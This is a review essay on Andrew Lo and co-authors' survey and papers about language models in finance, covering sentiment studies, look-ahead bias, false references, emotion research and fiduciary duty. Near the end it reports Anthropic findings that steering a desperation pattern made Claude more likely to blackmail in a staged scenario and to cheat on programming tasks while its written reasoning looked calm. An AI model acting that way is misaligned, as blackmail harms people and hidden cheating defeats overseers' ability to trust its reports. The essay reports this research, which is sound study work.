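# "From ELIZA to ChatGPT": Andrew Lo and his co-authors on language models in finance

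## The survey, the two papers that followed, and what they claim

*From ELIZA to ChatGPT*, by Lo, Singh and ChatGPT (2023), surveys natural language processing (NLP) and its uses in finance. NLP uses computers to analyse or produce human language, for example to score a news story as good or bad for a share price or to answer a typed question. The survey runs from early programs that followed hand-written rules, such as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, to large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict words by training on very large amounts of text, and can then answer questions and write. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chatbot that runs on an LLM.

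The survey's two human authors are Andrew W. Lo and Manish Singh. In 2024 Lo and Jillian Ross published two papers on the narrower question of whether an LLM could serve as a trusted financial adviser. These papers express more scepticism than the survey and contain most of the claims worth testing.

### Authors and publication history

Lo is a professor of finance at the MIT Sloan School of Management and directs MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering. MIT's biography of Lo lists research on investor behaviour, systemic risk, financial regulation and machine learning, along with several companies he co-founded, including the investment firm AlphaSimplex Group. Ross, who did not work on the survey, was a graduate student in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT when the 2024 papers appeared. According to MIT Sloan, Ross, Lo and another graduate student, Nina Gerszberg, are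 working on a three-part project on LLMs and financial advice. Ross is also first author of *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), a study of biases in models' economic choices. Singh, who did not work on the 2024 papers, appears on Lo's publication list as a co-author of the survey and of a separate 2024 study of ESG investing, which means choosing assets by environmental, social and governance ratings.

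The survey carries the date 20 April 2023 in MIT's online repository and fills pages 201 to 235 of the Journal of Portfolio Management, volume 49, number 7. It is an overview of how NLP developed from rules to deep learning (neural networks with many layers), what finance uses it for, which problems remain and where it may go next. Lo and colleagues state three key findings:

1. NLP in finance has changed a great deal over a few decades, as data, storage and computing power grew. It now serves asset management, risk management and impact investing, which aims at a social or environmental benefit as well as a return.
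2. LLMs such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT have significantly advanced these applications, because they can understand and generate human-like language.
3. NLP models will become "even more accessible and indispensable" once researchers solve the problems of biased data, heavy computing needs and inaccurate responses.

The third finding is a forecast that depends largely on whether engineers can stop LLMs from giving inaccurate answers. If they can't, the forecast would be much weaker, at least for any use in which a wrong answer costs a client money. The second finding also uses the word "understand", which is hard to justify from a survey of applications. A model may sort financial news correctly without understanding it in any demanding sense, and Lo, writing with Ross a year later, was more skeptical about what goes on inside these models.

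The two papers with Ross overlap so much that they are best read as two versions of one argument. *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* (2024) first appeared as a preprint by Lo and Ross on 14 January 2024, and the MIT Press published the final article on 1 August in a special issue of Harvard Data Science Review. Between those dates, on 27 March, an essay by Lo and Ross (2024), *Generative AI from Theory to Practice*, appeared in an MIT collection on generative AI. The abstracts of the essay and the article match almost word for word, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

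Both papers propose a research agenda, and Lo and Ross warn that solutions will probably take years. They chose financial advice as a test case for difficulties they also expect in medicine, law, education and other fields where people consult an expert. In the essay they name three challenges. An LLM must have expertise in the field and be able to tailor it to the client's situation; it must be trustworthy and keep to the client's ethical standards; and it must conform to regulation. In the preprint's abstract they name four, because they count expertise and tailoring separately. The published article's abstract, as given in Lo's publication list, lists three again. Ross (2024), in slides also titled *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?*, put expertise and tailoring under separate headings.

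The distinction between expertise and tailoring matters more than the number, as an exchange in the essay's appendix shows. Lo and Ross asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, whether they should invest in the stock market now. GPT-4 gave a disclaimer, then sound general advice to keep an emergency fund, diversify, invest a fixed sum at regular intervals and see a financial adviser. The response included no questions about the person. Any decent introductory book would contain the same advice, and Lo and Ross imagine a specialised model that would start with a request for more information from the client. A model can evidently do well on expertise and badly on tailoring, so the two need separate tests.

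The robo-advisers already on the market are programs that manage a client's portfolio automatically, usually by simple rules. Lo and Ross want successors that can hold a conversation, explain their recommendations and adapt to the client. One way to build such a system is fine-tuning, which means further training a general model on data from one field or task.

Hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, is an obstacle. The essay's appendix gives an example. Lo and Ross asked ChatGPT, running on the older GPT-3.5, to explain the tendency of prices to return to their average and to include references. It attributed the paper "Mean Reversion in Stock Prices" to Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch and dated it 1991, but James Poterba and Lawrence Summers wrote it in 1987. Because a reader who looked up the title would find a real paper, this kind of error is harder to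 notice than a wholly invented reference.

The other obstacle is fiduciary duty, an adviser's legal duty to act with care and in the client's best interest. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, explains that this means placing the client's interests above the adviser's own. An adviser under this duty may not steer a client into a fund merely because it pays a commission.

### ChatGPT as a co-author

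Lo and colleagues explain in the abstract that they used a chatbot as a co-author to illustrate what current NLP models could do. They also include helping to write the survey itself among the tasks for which LLMs are useful.

The article is modest evidence that in early 2023 a chatbot could contribute to work that two specialists would sign and a professional journal would print. That was worth showing for a product that had been public for about five months. But readers see the model's prose only after people who know the subject have had the chance to correct it. To judge how much the model contributed, one would need its raw drafts, the prompts and a count of the mistakes that Lo and Singh removed. Lo could see that the mean-reversion reference was wrong, but a retired teacher with a pension to invest probably could not, so a test of the model's reliability would require many articles,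 including some by people who could not spot such mistakes.

Writing a survey also differs from advising a client, because expert readers can object to a survey and a weak paragraph in it won't cost anyone their savings.

The byline conflicted with rules that two of the best-known scientific journals had just made. At least four articles had already credited ChatGPT as a co-author, according to Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023). In an editorial of 26 January 2023, Nature announced two principles for all Springer Nature journals. No LLM could be credited as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and an AI tool cannot take that responsibility. Researchers who used an LLM also had to say so, normally in the methods or acknowledgements.

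H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, went further the next day in Science (2023). Thorp barred AI programs from authorship and their text, figures and images from papers. Thorp argued that authors certify their work as original, whereas text from ChatGPT is plagiarised from ChatGPT. Breaking the rule would count as scientific misconduct, just as doctoring images does. Thorp also worried about detection, since academic reviewers in a recent study had caught only 63% of the abstracts ChatGPT wrote. Neither ruling bound Lo and Singh, because the Journal of Portfolio Management belongs to neither group.

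Thorp's ban on AI-written text lasted less than ten months. *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reported in November that the Science journals would accept AI-generated text and figures if authors acknowledged and explained the use. Most publishers now take that position, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and PNAS, according to MIT Comm Lab (2023) guidance updated in November 2026. Nature's argument about accountability is the stronger of the two, because disclosure does not resolve it. ChatGPT cannot issue a correction or lose its reputation, so Lo and Singh alone are responsible for every sentence of the survey. The 2024 papers raise a similar problem with higher stakes, because somebody has to be liable when a client acts on a model's bad advice.

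### The claims to be tested

The survey makes the most general claim, that LLMs widen what NLP can do in finance. This has since become a common view in the industry. CFA Institute's *Natural Language Processing*, a 2025 summary of a book chapter by Francesco Fabozzi, describes a move from single-task tools to general-purpose systems. However, a system that handles many tasks may do each of them no better than a cheap specialised program, and only a comparison on the same financial texts can show whether it does better.

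Lo and colleagues also list what holds the technology back. In the abstract they name scarce data and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model get them wrong. A company might, for instance, word a poor earnings report so that software scores it as good. Their third key finding adds biased data, the cost of computing and inaccurate answers. In the MIT essay, Lo and Ross explain that data are scarce because good financial datasets are often expensive and proprietary, and market data are noisy.

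The essay claims that finance needs LLMs of its own, which developers could make by fine-tuning a general model or building a specialised one from scratch. Lo and Ross base this need on the legal, ethical and regulatory setting of finance, but their main example, BloombergGPT, is about accuracy. The data company Bloomberg trained this model with its large private collection of financial text. Lo and Ross report that it beat other language models at sentiment analysis of financial news (scoring a text as positive, negative or neutral) and at picking out the names of people, companies and places. The claims about accuracy and about the setting of finance seem to be separate, so evidence for one does little to support the other. For example, a model could be the best available at analysing financial news and still be useless on an adviser's legal duties.

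Lo and Ross also claim that as LLMs grow, they gain abilities that nobody would have predicted from smaller models, and their behaviour becomes harder to explain and predict. It becomes very difficult to tell which part of the training data or the network led to a given answer. In the essay, they argue that this opacity and unpredictability together keep LLMs out of many financial settings, because an adviser must be able to explain a recommendation to a client and to a regulator.

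Lo and Ross are harshest about empathy. They call an LLM "inherently sociopathic" by comparison with a typical human, meaning that it produces a shallow imitation of emotion from patterns in its training text and has no deeper model of what other people feel. They add that even the largest model appears to lack the sense of responsibility and ethics that the law requires of a human adviser. They hedge both claims ("as best can be determined", "currently appears"), and rightly so, because the essay reports no experiment on either. The article's abstract is milder, describing trustworthiness and adherence to the user's ethical standards as challenges still to meet. Experiments can show how a model treats clients, but deciding whether it has anything that should be called empathy also requires theory.

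The last claim, also from the essay, is about who could gain from LLMs and who could get hurt. Lo and Ross report that 15,114 investment advisers managed $114.1 trillion for 61.9 million clients in 2022. They think LLMs could bring good, cheap financial planning to people who cannot afford it now. They also think badly trained models could mislead investors, irreparably damage savings and possibly threaten the stability of the financial system.

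Lo and Ross compare the danger to the financial system with the collapse of the American broker Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012 a fault in Knight's trading software sent out a flood of unintended orders, which caused large swings in the prices of 148 shares within half an hour and cost the firm $457.6 million, its entire capital. Lo and Ross ask the reader to imagine ordinary investors using similar software through a simple chat window. The case shows how fast an automated error can ruin a firm that everyone thought technically excellent. It is weaker support for the fear about the whole system, because the software was not a language model and the damage was largely confined to Knight, which a competitor bought that December.

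## Tests on financial text: from ELIZA's rules to language models

Lo and colleagues claim that LLMs have significantly advanced the use of NLP in finance. Assessing that claim requires knowing how older methods worked and how much they could already do. The survey outlines this history, but the experiments and results come from other researchers.

### Rules and word lists

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. In its best-known version, the program imitated a psychotherapist. It searched a typed sentence for a keyword, used a rule attached to that keyword to split the sentence into parts, and put some of the parts into a template. For example, if a user typed "It seems that you hate me", a rule for the keyword "you" split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program then replied by putting the third part, "hate", into the template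 "What makes you think I ___ you?"

ELIZA did not store the meaning of "hate", and the same rule would have worked on "owe". When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". This suits a therapist, who can let the patient supply the content, but a client who asks about a pension needs facts, which ELIZA did not have.

Finance made more use of a simpler technique, counting how many words in a text appear on lists of positive and negative terms. Paul Tetlock's *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007) is the best-known early test. Tetlock used a program to sort the words of a daily Wall Street Journal column about the stock market, from 1984 to 1999, into 77 categories from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary. He combined the counts into a single measure of pessimism and checked whether it predicted the next day's Dow Jones return after allowing for recent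 returns and trading volume. When pessimism was one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary swing), the next day's return was about 0.08 percentage points lower. Prices recovered over the following week, which suggests that the column reflected a passing mood more than news about what companies were worth.

The general dictionary was a poor fit for company accounts. An earnings report might say, "Sales were strong, the tax charge was smaller, and we repaid a long-term liability." All of this is good news, but scoring it with a general list that treats "tax", "charge" and "liability" as negative would give one positive word and three negative ones, for a score of −2. In accounts, these words are names of entries. CFA Institute gives "liability" and "charge" as examples of terms that general lists misclassify.

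Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald measured the problem in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011). In US annual reports, almost three-quarters of the words counted as negative using the Harvard list were not usually negative in a financial context. Loughran and McDonald compiled new word lists for such reports. "Strong" is on their positive list and none of the three accounting words is on their negative list, so the invented sentence now scores +1. But counting words still ignores their order, so "sales were not strong" would also score +1.

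### Word vectors, attention and FinBERT

Later methods represent each word as a vector, a list of often a few hundred numbers that a program assigns based on the words that usually appear near it. "Profit" and "earnings" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors are close together even though nobody wrote a rule to link them. Early versions gave each word only one vector, so "charge" had the same numbers in an accounting note, a criminal case and a battery manual.

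Attention, the central mechanism of modern language models, adjusts each word's vector to the words around it. For every word, the network calculates how relevant each other word is, converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the words' vectors. In "the tax charge was smaller", the vector for "charge" can take a large share from "tax" and some from "smaller", so that it represents a cost that fell. The network repeats this step in many layers.

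Dogu Araci's FinBERT, released in 2019, applied attention to financial sentiment. Araci started from BERT, a Google model with 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Djagba and Odinakachukwu (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities and Limitations of FinGPT Model in Financial NLP Applications*, list BERT's training text as 3.3 billion general words. Araci added 29 million words of financial text, then trained the model on sentences that people had labelled positive, negative or neutral. FinBERT classified new sentences correctly about 86% of the time, well ahead of older methods. However, ordinary BERT reached about 85% with the same labelled sentences and no extra financial text, so the extra text improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

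### Whether finance needs its own models

That result counts against the claim by Lo and Ross that finance needs its own LLMs, at least on accuracy. The argument for the claim is plausible. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025) says that a general model may misread words such as "yield" and "derivative", which have special meanings in finance. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) adds that careful fine-tuning can help a small model outperform much larger ones on a specific task.

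BloombergGPT, the main example in the essay by Lo and Ross, has 50 billion parameters. Researchers at Bloomberg trained it on 363 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. In their own tests in 2023, it averaged about 63 points out of 100 on five financial tasks, while BLOOM, a general model more than three times its size, averaged about 54.

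Bloomberg did not compare its model with ChatGPT or GPT-4. Later in 2023, Xianzhi Li and colleagues tried GPT-4 on one of the same tests, a set of linked arithmetic questions about company reports. GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly, compared with about 43% for BloombergGPT. Training on a huge private archive had put BloombergGPT ahead of the open models of the day, but it was not enough to match the best general model.

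More recent comparisons have had mixed results. Djagba and Odinakachukwu tested FinGPT, a family of open models built by fine-tuning general ones on financial text. FinGPT often came close to GPT-4 at scoring sentiment and sorting headlines. It did much worse at summarising and at answering questions, especially when the answer depended on getting numbers right.

One of their tests also shows how much such scores can depend on a single setting. They asked FinGPT to pick out people, organisations and places in 98 sentences, and measured the result with an F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false ones. Cutting the maximum length of the model's answer from 64 tokens to 34 raised the score from 38% to about 69%. A gap of a few points between two models on a test of this size is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

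The best evidence for specialised models comes from a benchmark based on a study of 804 people, including analysts, regulators and members of the public. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of LLMs across academic fields, the finance-trained models Tongyi-Finance-14B and CFGPT2-7B beat general-purpose ones at giving relevant, usable answers over several turns of conversation. But a wrong answer can seem usable, especially to someone who doesn't know the subject. In Ntale's simulated trading test (*AI Trading*, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo earned the highest return, and FinGPT was competitive after adjusting for risk. This is weak evidence for or against specialised models, because the trading was simulated and the test comes from a master's paper.

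On accuracy alone, a finance-trained model is sometimes useful but rarely necessary. A firm that sorts millions of headlines may well prefer a small specialised model because it costs less to run. General models did better on questions that need reasoning, even though these comparisons mostly used versions from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have since overtaken.

### Predicting share prices from headlines

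A sentiment score is worth money to an investor only if it helps predict future prices. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, ran the best-known test of this with an LLM, and updated it in October 2025. They collected 159,137 headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. They told GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and judge whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price in the short term. They scored good news as 1, bad news as −1 and uncertain news as 0.

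One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a large share buyback. A commercial sentiment tool scored the headline 0.65 for Humana, which means good news. GPT-4 rated it as bad for Humana, because the company's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid. No word list could make that distinction, since the same words are good news for Cigna but bad for Humana.

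Lopez-Lira and Tang then formed a portfolio by buying shares with good news and shorting those with bad news (selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls). The portfolio would have gained on 93.3% of days if it could have captured the market's first reaction to overnight news. Nobody could have made these trades without seeing the news early, because prices had already moved by the time the market opened. The 93.3% is best read as evidence that GPT-4 understood the news very well.

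The profit test used a portfolio that bought at the opening price and sold at the close. It gained on 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day. Its annualized Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by volatility, was 2.97, which would be extraordinarily high for a real fund.

The strategy's profit depends heavily on trading costs. The portfolio had a turnover of about 190% a day, so a cost of 0.2% for buying and selling a share would take roughly 0.38% a day, more than the strategy earned. Lopez-Lira and Tang find it unprofitable at that cost, although at 0.05% the money would still have more than quadrupled over the period. Most of the gain came from short sales, and the effect was much stronger in small companies, whose shares are harder to trade cheaply. Professional traders with very low costs are best placed to profit.

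The returns also shrank, with the Sharpe ratio falling from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices adjusted faster as more investors used LLMs. The decline fits their theory, but two and a half years of data are not enough to rule out a change in market conditions as the cause.

In the same test, the finance-trained model FinBERT did nearly as well as GPT-4 on the first reaction, with gains on 90% of days, but its Sharpe ratio for the tradable part was −0.33. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because FinBERT rated three-quarters of the overnight headlines as neutral, which left the portfolio with far fewer headlines to trade on.

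### Look-ahead bias

The researchers deliberately chose headlines published after the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended. That data stopped in September 2021, a month before the first headline. With older headlines, GPT-4 could have "predicted" price moves from newspaper reports in its training text. This error, called look-ahead bias, occurs when a test of past predictions uses information that was not available at the time.

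On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model put a probability of about 99.99% on "up". If a researcher showed this model the original headline and it answered "good news", that would not be evidence that it could judge the headline.

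Gao and colleagues turned this into a general test. For each company and date, they added the model's probabilities for "up" and "down", leaving out "unknown", to measure how strongly it recalled the day. During the period covered by the training data, Llama's reading of a headline predicted returns better on days it recalled more strongly. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between its reading and returns by about a third. For headlines from 2024, after the training data ended, recall dropped almost to zero and no longer strengthened that link.

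Another solution is to train models only on text from before a certain date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve small models this way, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and used each to assess the following year's headlines. A portfolio based on these assessments of 61,290 headlines had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. The ratio rose to 3.65 when they used the newest model for every year, including years covered by its training data. About an eighth of that higher ratio therefore came from look-ahead bias.

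These results also complicate Lopez-Lira and Tang's conclusion that the skill appears only in large models. In their tests, GPT-2 and similar models failed completely. DatedGPT has 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest GPT-2 and a thousandth of the common estimate for GPT-4. The two studies use different headlines and years, so their ratios are not directly comparable, but size is evidently not the whole explanation. Before Yan and colleagues trained their models to follow instructions, the models reached only 0.78.

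Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, found even less benefit from training on later text. They trained larger dated models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and used the vectors that the models produced for Dow Jones news stories instead of asking the models questions. They combined these vectors into portfolios, with weights based on past returns. From 2014 to May 2020, the portfolios had Sharpe ratios of roughly 1.0 to 1.5, close to those from versions of the models trained on text up to 2024. Kelly and colleagues think the likely reason is that training on later text makes a model better at predicting words but doesn't necessarily make its vectors better at predicting returns.

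In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) study twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025. They report that what each model had learned before its training cutoff was associated with later share returns, even after controlling for standard valuation measures. Public text thus seems to contain some information that prices take time to reflect.

Look-ahead bias can remain even when a language model was trained only on text from before the test period. Many systems search a collection of documents before they answer, and *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that the search component is itself a trained model. If that component learned from later text, it may favour passages whose importance became clear only afterwards.

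### Scarce data, adversarial inputs and computing cost

Data scarcity, the first obstacle listed in the survey's abstract, has eased for people who want to use a model. Older methods needed thousands of examples labeled with the right answer, and CFA Institute notes that a shortage of such labels often held them back in finance. Lopez-Lira and Tang compared GPT-4 with models trained on actual share returns. The models trained on returns had a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 on overnight news, with about 106,000 observations, but 1.71 on news released during the trading day, with about 26,000. GPT-4, which had no such training, scored 2.63 on the smaller set.

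Data for testing are still scarce. Only headlines published after a model's training cutoff are certain to be free of look-ahead bias, and Gao and colleagues point out that this period is short for popular models, which makes it hard to tell skill from luck. When a new model has a later cutoff, researchers have to wait for new headlines to accumulate again. The private data that Lo and Ross complain about in their essay still aren't free.

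Adversarial inputs, the other challenge the survey names, show little sign of becoming less of a problem. Sean Cao and colleagues found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023) that after Loughran and McDonald published their word list, companies whose reports attracted more automated readers began to avoid the negative words on it. That is legal and fairly mild, but it shows that a scoring method can lose accuracy once the people it scores know how it works. An LLM is harder to fool by swapping single words, but someone could design a text to exploit its own weaknesses. Finance professionals at a workshop for the Alan Turing Institute's *The Impact of Large Language Models in Finance* (2024) named adversarial effects as a risk that firms must manage. None of the headline studies tested for deliberate manipulation, so their good results apply to ordinary news.

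Computing cost, which Lo and colleagues mention in their third key finding, has fallen for most uses. Bloomberg budgeted about 1.3 million hours of processor time for BloombergGPT. Yan and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours for each of their models, which are far smaller but still good enough to sort headlines. Fine-tuning also takes less computing than it used to. FinGPT uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. Kelly and colleagues, who also used it, say it reduced the quantity of numbers to be trained more than a hundredfold. An investor who only wants headlines scored can pay a provider for each query instead of training a model.

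Gao and colleagues still describe training dated models from scratch as expensive, and a researcher who wants to test a long period needs a separate model for each year. The twelve DatedGPT models took about 24,000 hours to train, at 2,000 hours each.

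## Arguments from theory: whether a fluent model can be a trusted adviser

Scoring a headline is a narrow task, and researchers can soon check the score against prices. A financial adviser's job is broader and includes explaining decisions, calming frightened clients and putting their interests first. Lo and Ross doubt that current LLMs can do all this, mostly for reasons drawn from how the models work, economics and evolutionary biology.

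### Emergence and opacity

Lo and Ross begin their argument with emergent abilities, the unpredicted gains that come with scale. They take the idea from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Lo and Ross think scale also makes a model's answers hard to trace and its training text hard to audit in full.

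Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, object that many of the jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent (a good enough approximation here), the chance that the whole answer is right is p^L. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises this chance from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average number of wrong digits, 5(1 − p), falls in equal steps from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The same steady improvement therefore looks sudden if the score counts only fully correct answers and smooth if it counts wrong digits.

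Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. When they switched the LaMDA family of models to a score based on the probability the model assigned to the right answer, the jumps in performance disappeared.

Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 gets three of the four digits right but is off by 7,000. A client would not accept that error in a pension statement, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right test of an adviser.

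Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that scores on two sets of exam questions rose abruptly once a model's training error fell below a certain level, even on continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models of the same design, trained from different random starting points, fall into separate clusters of good and bad performers. Abrupt gains therefore seem real in some cases, but developers who track training error and repeat their training runs can anticipate more of them than Lo and Ross suggest.

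None of this makes a model less opaque, because a model that improves smoothly can be just as hard to explain. A better objection is that human advisers can't trace their advice to particular neurons either. Clients and regulators want reasons they can check, such as "you retire in three years, so you can't wait for shares to recover", and an LLM can supply those. But the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its advice.

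### False references

In the essay's example of hallucination, ChatGPT credited Poterba and Summers's paper on mean reversion to Diebold and Rudebusch. Lo and Ross attribute hallucinations to false statements and faulty logic in the training text. That explains some errors but probably not this one, since few texts can have named the wrong authors for the paper. A program that predicts likely words can also join a real title to the names of two real economists even if they never appeared together in its training text.

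In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature*, Erdem and colleagues (2024) measured how often chatbots give false references in finance. Of the 150 references they checked from each chatbot, 20.0% of GPT-4o's were false, 21.3% of o1-preview's and 76.7% of Gemini Advanced's. With samples of this size, the difference between the two OpenAI models is not meaningful, but the gap between them and Gemini is far too large to be chance. False references were more common on newer topics.

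More recent studies cover other fields. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without web search for references in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The share that Naser could not match to a real publication ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor. These figures are slightly too high, because a follow-up check found that 8 of 75 references classed as hallucinated did exist. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for classic work. *GhostCite* (2026) shows the same pattern more strongly, with the share of false references rising from about 28% for those dated 2000 to about 99% for those dated 2025.

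Naser's matching formula gives a title 60 points out of 100, the authors 20 and the year 20, and counts 80 as a confirmed match. ChatGPT's mean-reversion reference had the right title but the wrong authors and year, so it would score 60 and fail. If ChatGPT had got the year right, the reference would have scored 80 and passed despite the wrong authors. Automated checks are thus weakest against the kind of error that Lo and Ross found.

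Web search helps a good deal. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems with search had probably never existed. Business had the lowest rate of dead links among 32 fields, at 5.4%. When they gave three models a tool for checking links, the rate of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. The tool cannot detect whether the page behind a working link supports the claim.

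Newer models have since replaced the ones in all these tests, so the exact rates are out of date. The tests also covered only references, which Naser's models never gave unless asked. A client who asks about a pension is more likely to get a wrong contribution limit with no reference.

### Whether a model can understand a client's feelings

Lo and Ross think the way LLMs are built makes them sociopathic, in that they have no deep model of other people's feelings. They think this makes the models glib, since an LLM can argue either side of a question when neither side matters to it. They concede that much financial work needs no empathy, but they worry about a robo-adviser that delivers good and bad advice in the same pleasant, convincing tone.

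Researchers at Anthropic have since looked for emotion inside one of the company's own models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They derived a pattern, or vector, for each emotion by averaging the network's internal activity over the stories about that emotion and subtracting the average across all emotions. The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, the fear pattern grew stronger when the dose of painkiller a user reported taking was raised to a dangerous level.

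In one test prompt, a user had just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. Claude's reply began with concern. Across this and seven other prompts, the emotion patterns at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those at the start of the reply, so the model was not just echoing the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate patterns for the speaker's emotions and the other person's.

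This is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs do not represent other people's emotions. The patterns also affect what the model does. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the pattern for desperation, Claude became more likely to blackmail someone in a staged scenario. Outside Anthropic, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports a similar arrangement of positive and negative emotions in two small open models.

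Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that Claude feels anything. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares this use of "emotion" with a laptop's "memory", which stores and retrieves information without any experience of remembering. The patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words. A search for a pattern that tracked a speaker's mood throughout a conversation found nothing convincing.

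Human sociopaths often read other people's feelings well but don't care about them. Showing that a model represents a client's fear therefore answers the charge that it is "sociopathic" as Lo and Ross define the word, but it doesn't remove the danger that the model recognizes the fear without caring about the client. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), researchers directly adjusted a model's emotion circuits and got it to express their chosen emotion more than 99% of the time. A brokerage firm could use the same method to make a sales pitch sound caring.

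Lo has become more impressed with the models' manner. Vereckey reports in *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* that Lo asked ChatGPT what someone should do after losing more than 25% of their life savings in the stock market. In 2022 it gave reasonable advice in a neutral tone, along with one suggestion that would not suit most investors. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, began by saying it was sorry and that such a loss can feel "gut wrenching". The newer reply is better for a frightened client, who may be less likely to sell everything when prices are lowest. But it is poor evidence about what happens inside the model, because a shallow imitation of empathy would start the same way.

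The emotion research also bears on the explanations an adviser must give. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes programming tasks that Claude could pass only by cheating. Strengthening the desperation pattern made Claude cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A client who read only that reasoning would have missed part of why Claude cheated.

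### Fiduciary duty and the tax example

Lo and Ross treat aligning a financial LLM with the investor's interests as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to monitor. The usual remedies are to pay the agent for good results or punish bad conduct, but it is not obvious how either would work on software. There may also be several principals. As MIT CSAIL points out, a brokerage firm could instruct a model to favour products that pay the firm commission, and the model's developer may have built in constraints that conflict with the client's interests.

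The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reads the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as imposing a duty of care and a duty of loyalty on advisers. The duty of care means they must learn enough about a client's finances and goals to give advice in that client's best interest. The duty of loyalty means they must not put their own interests first and must disclose conflicts fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Human advisers who breach these duties risk regulatory penalties, lawsuits and sometimes prosecution.

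A registered firm owes the same duties when it uses software. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other tools. It is less clear whether the law treats a general chatbot as an adviser. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers those who advise others about securities for pay, but it exempts publishers of impersonal commentary. The more a chatbot tailors its answers to one client, the less likely it is to fall under that exemption.

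In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their predictive software, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. In the talk that Vereckey reports, Lo said that regulators were trying to learn about AI but the industry was moving faster, and that "guardrails do not exist". That claim is too strong for registered firms, but it fairly describes the position of someone who takes investment advice from a general chatbot.

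Lo and Ross are optimistic that a model could learn ethics from the law. They list seven acts of Congress, from the Securities Act of 1933 to the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, and describe the history behind them as a fossil record of the ways bad actors have exploited clients. An LLM could learn from past cases as securities lawyers do, only faster. Vereckey's *Can generative AI provide trusted financial advice?* describes a first attempt, in which Lo's team gave models a searchable collection of financial lawsuits. Lo reported that GPT-4 was relatively fair in this setting and that other models showed biases.

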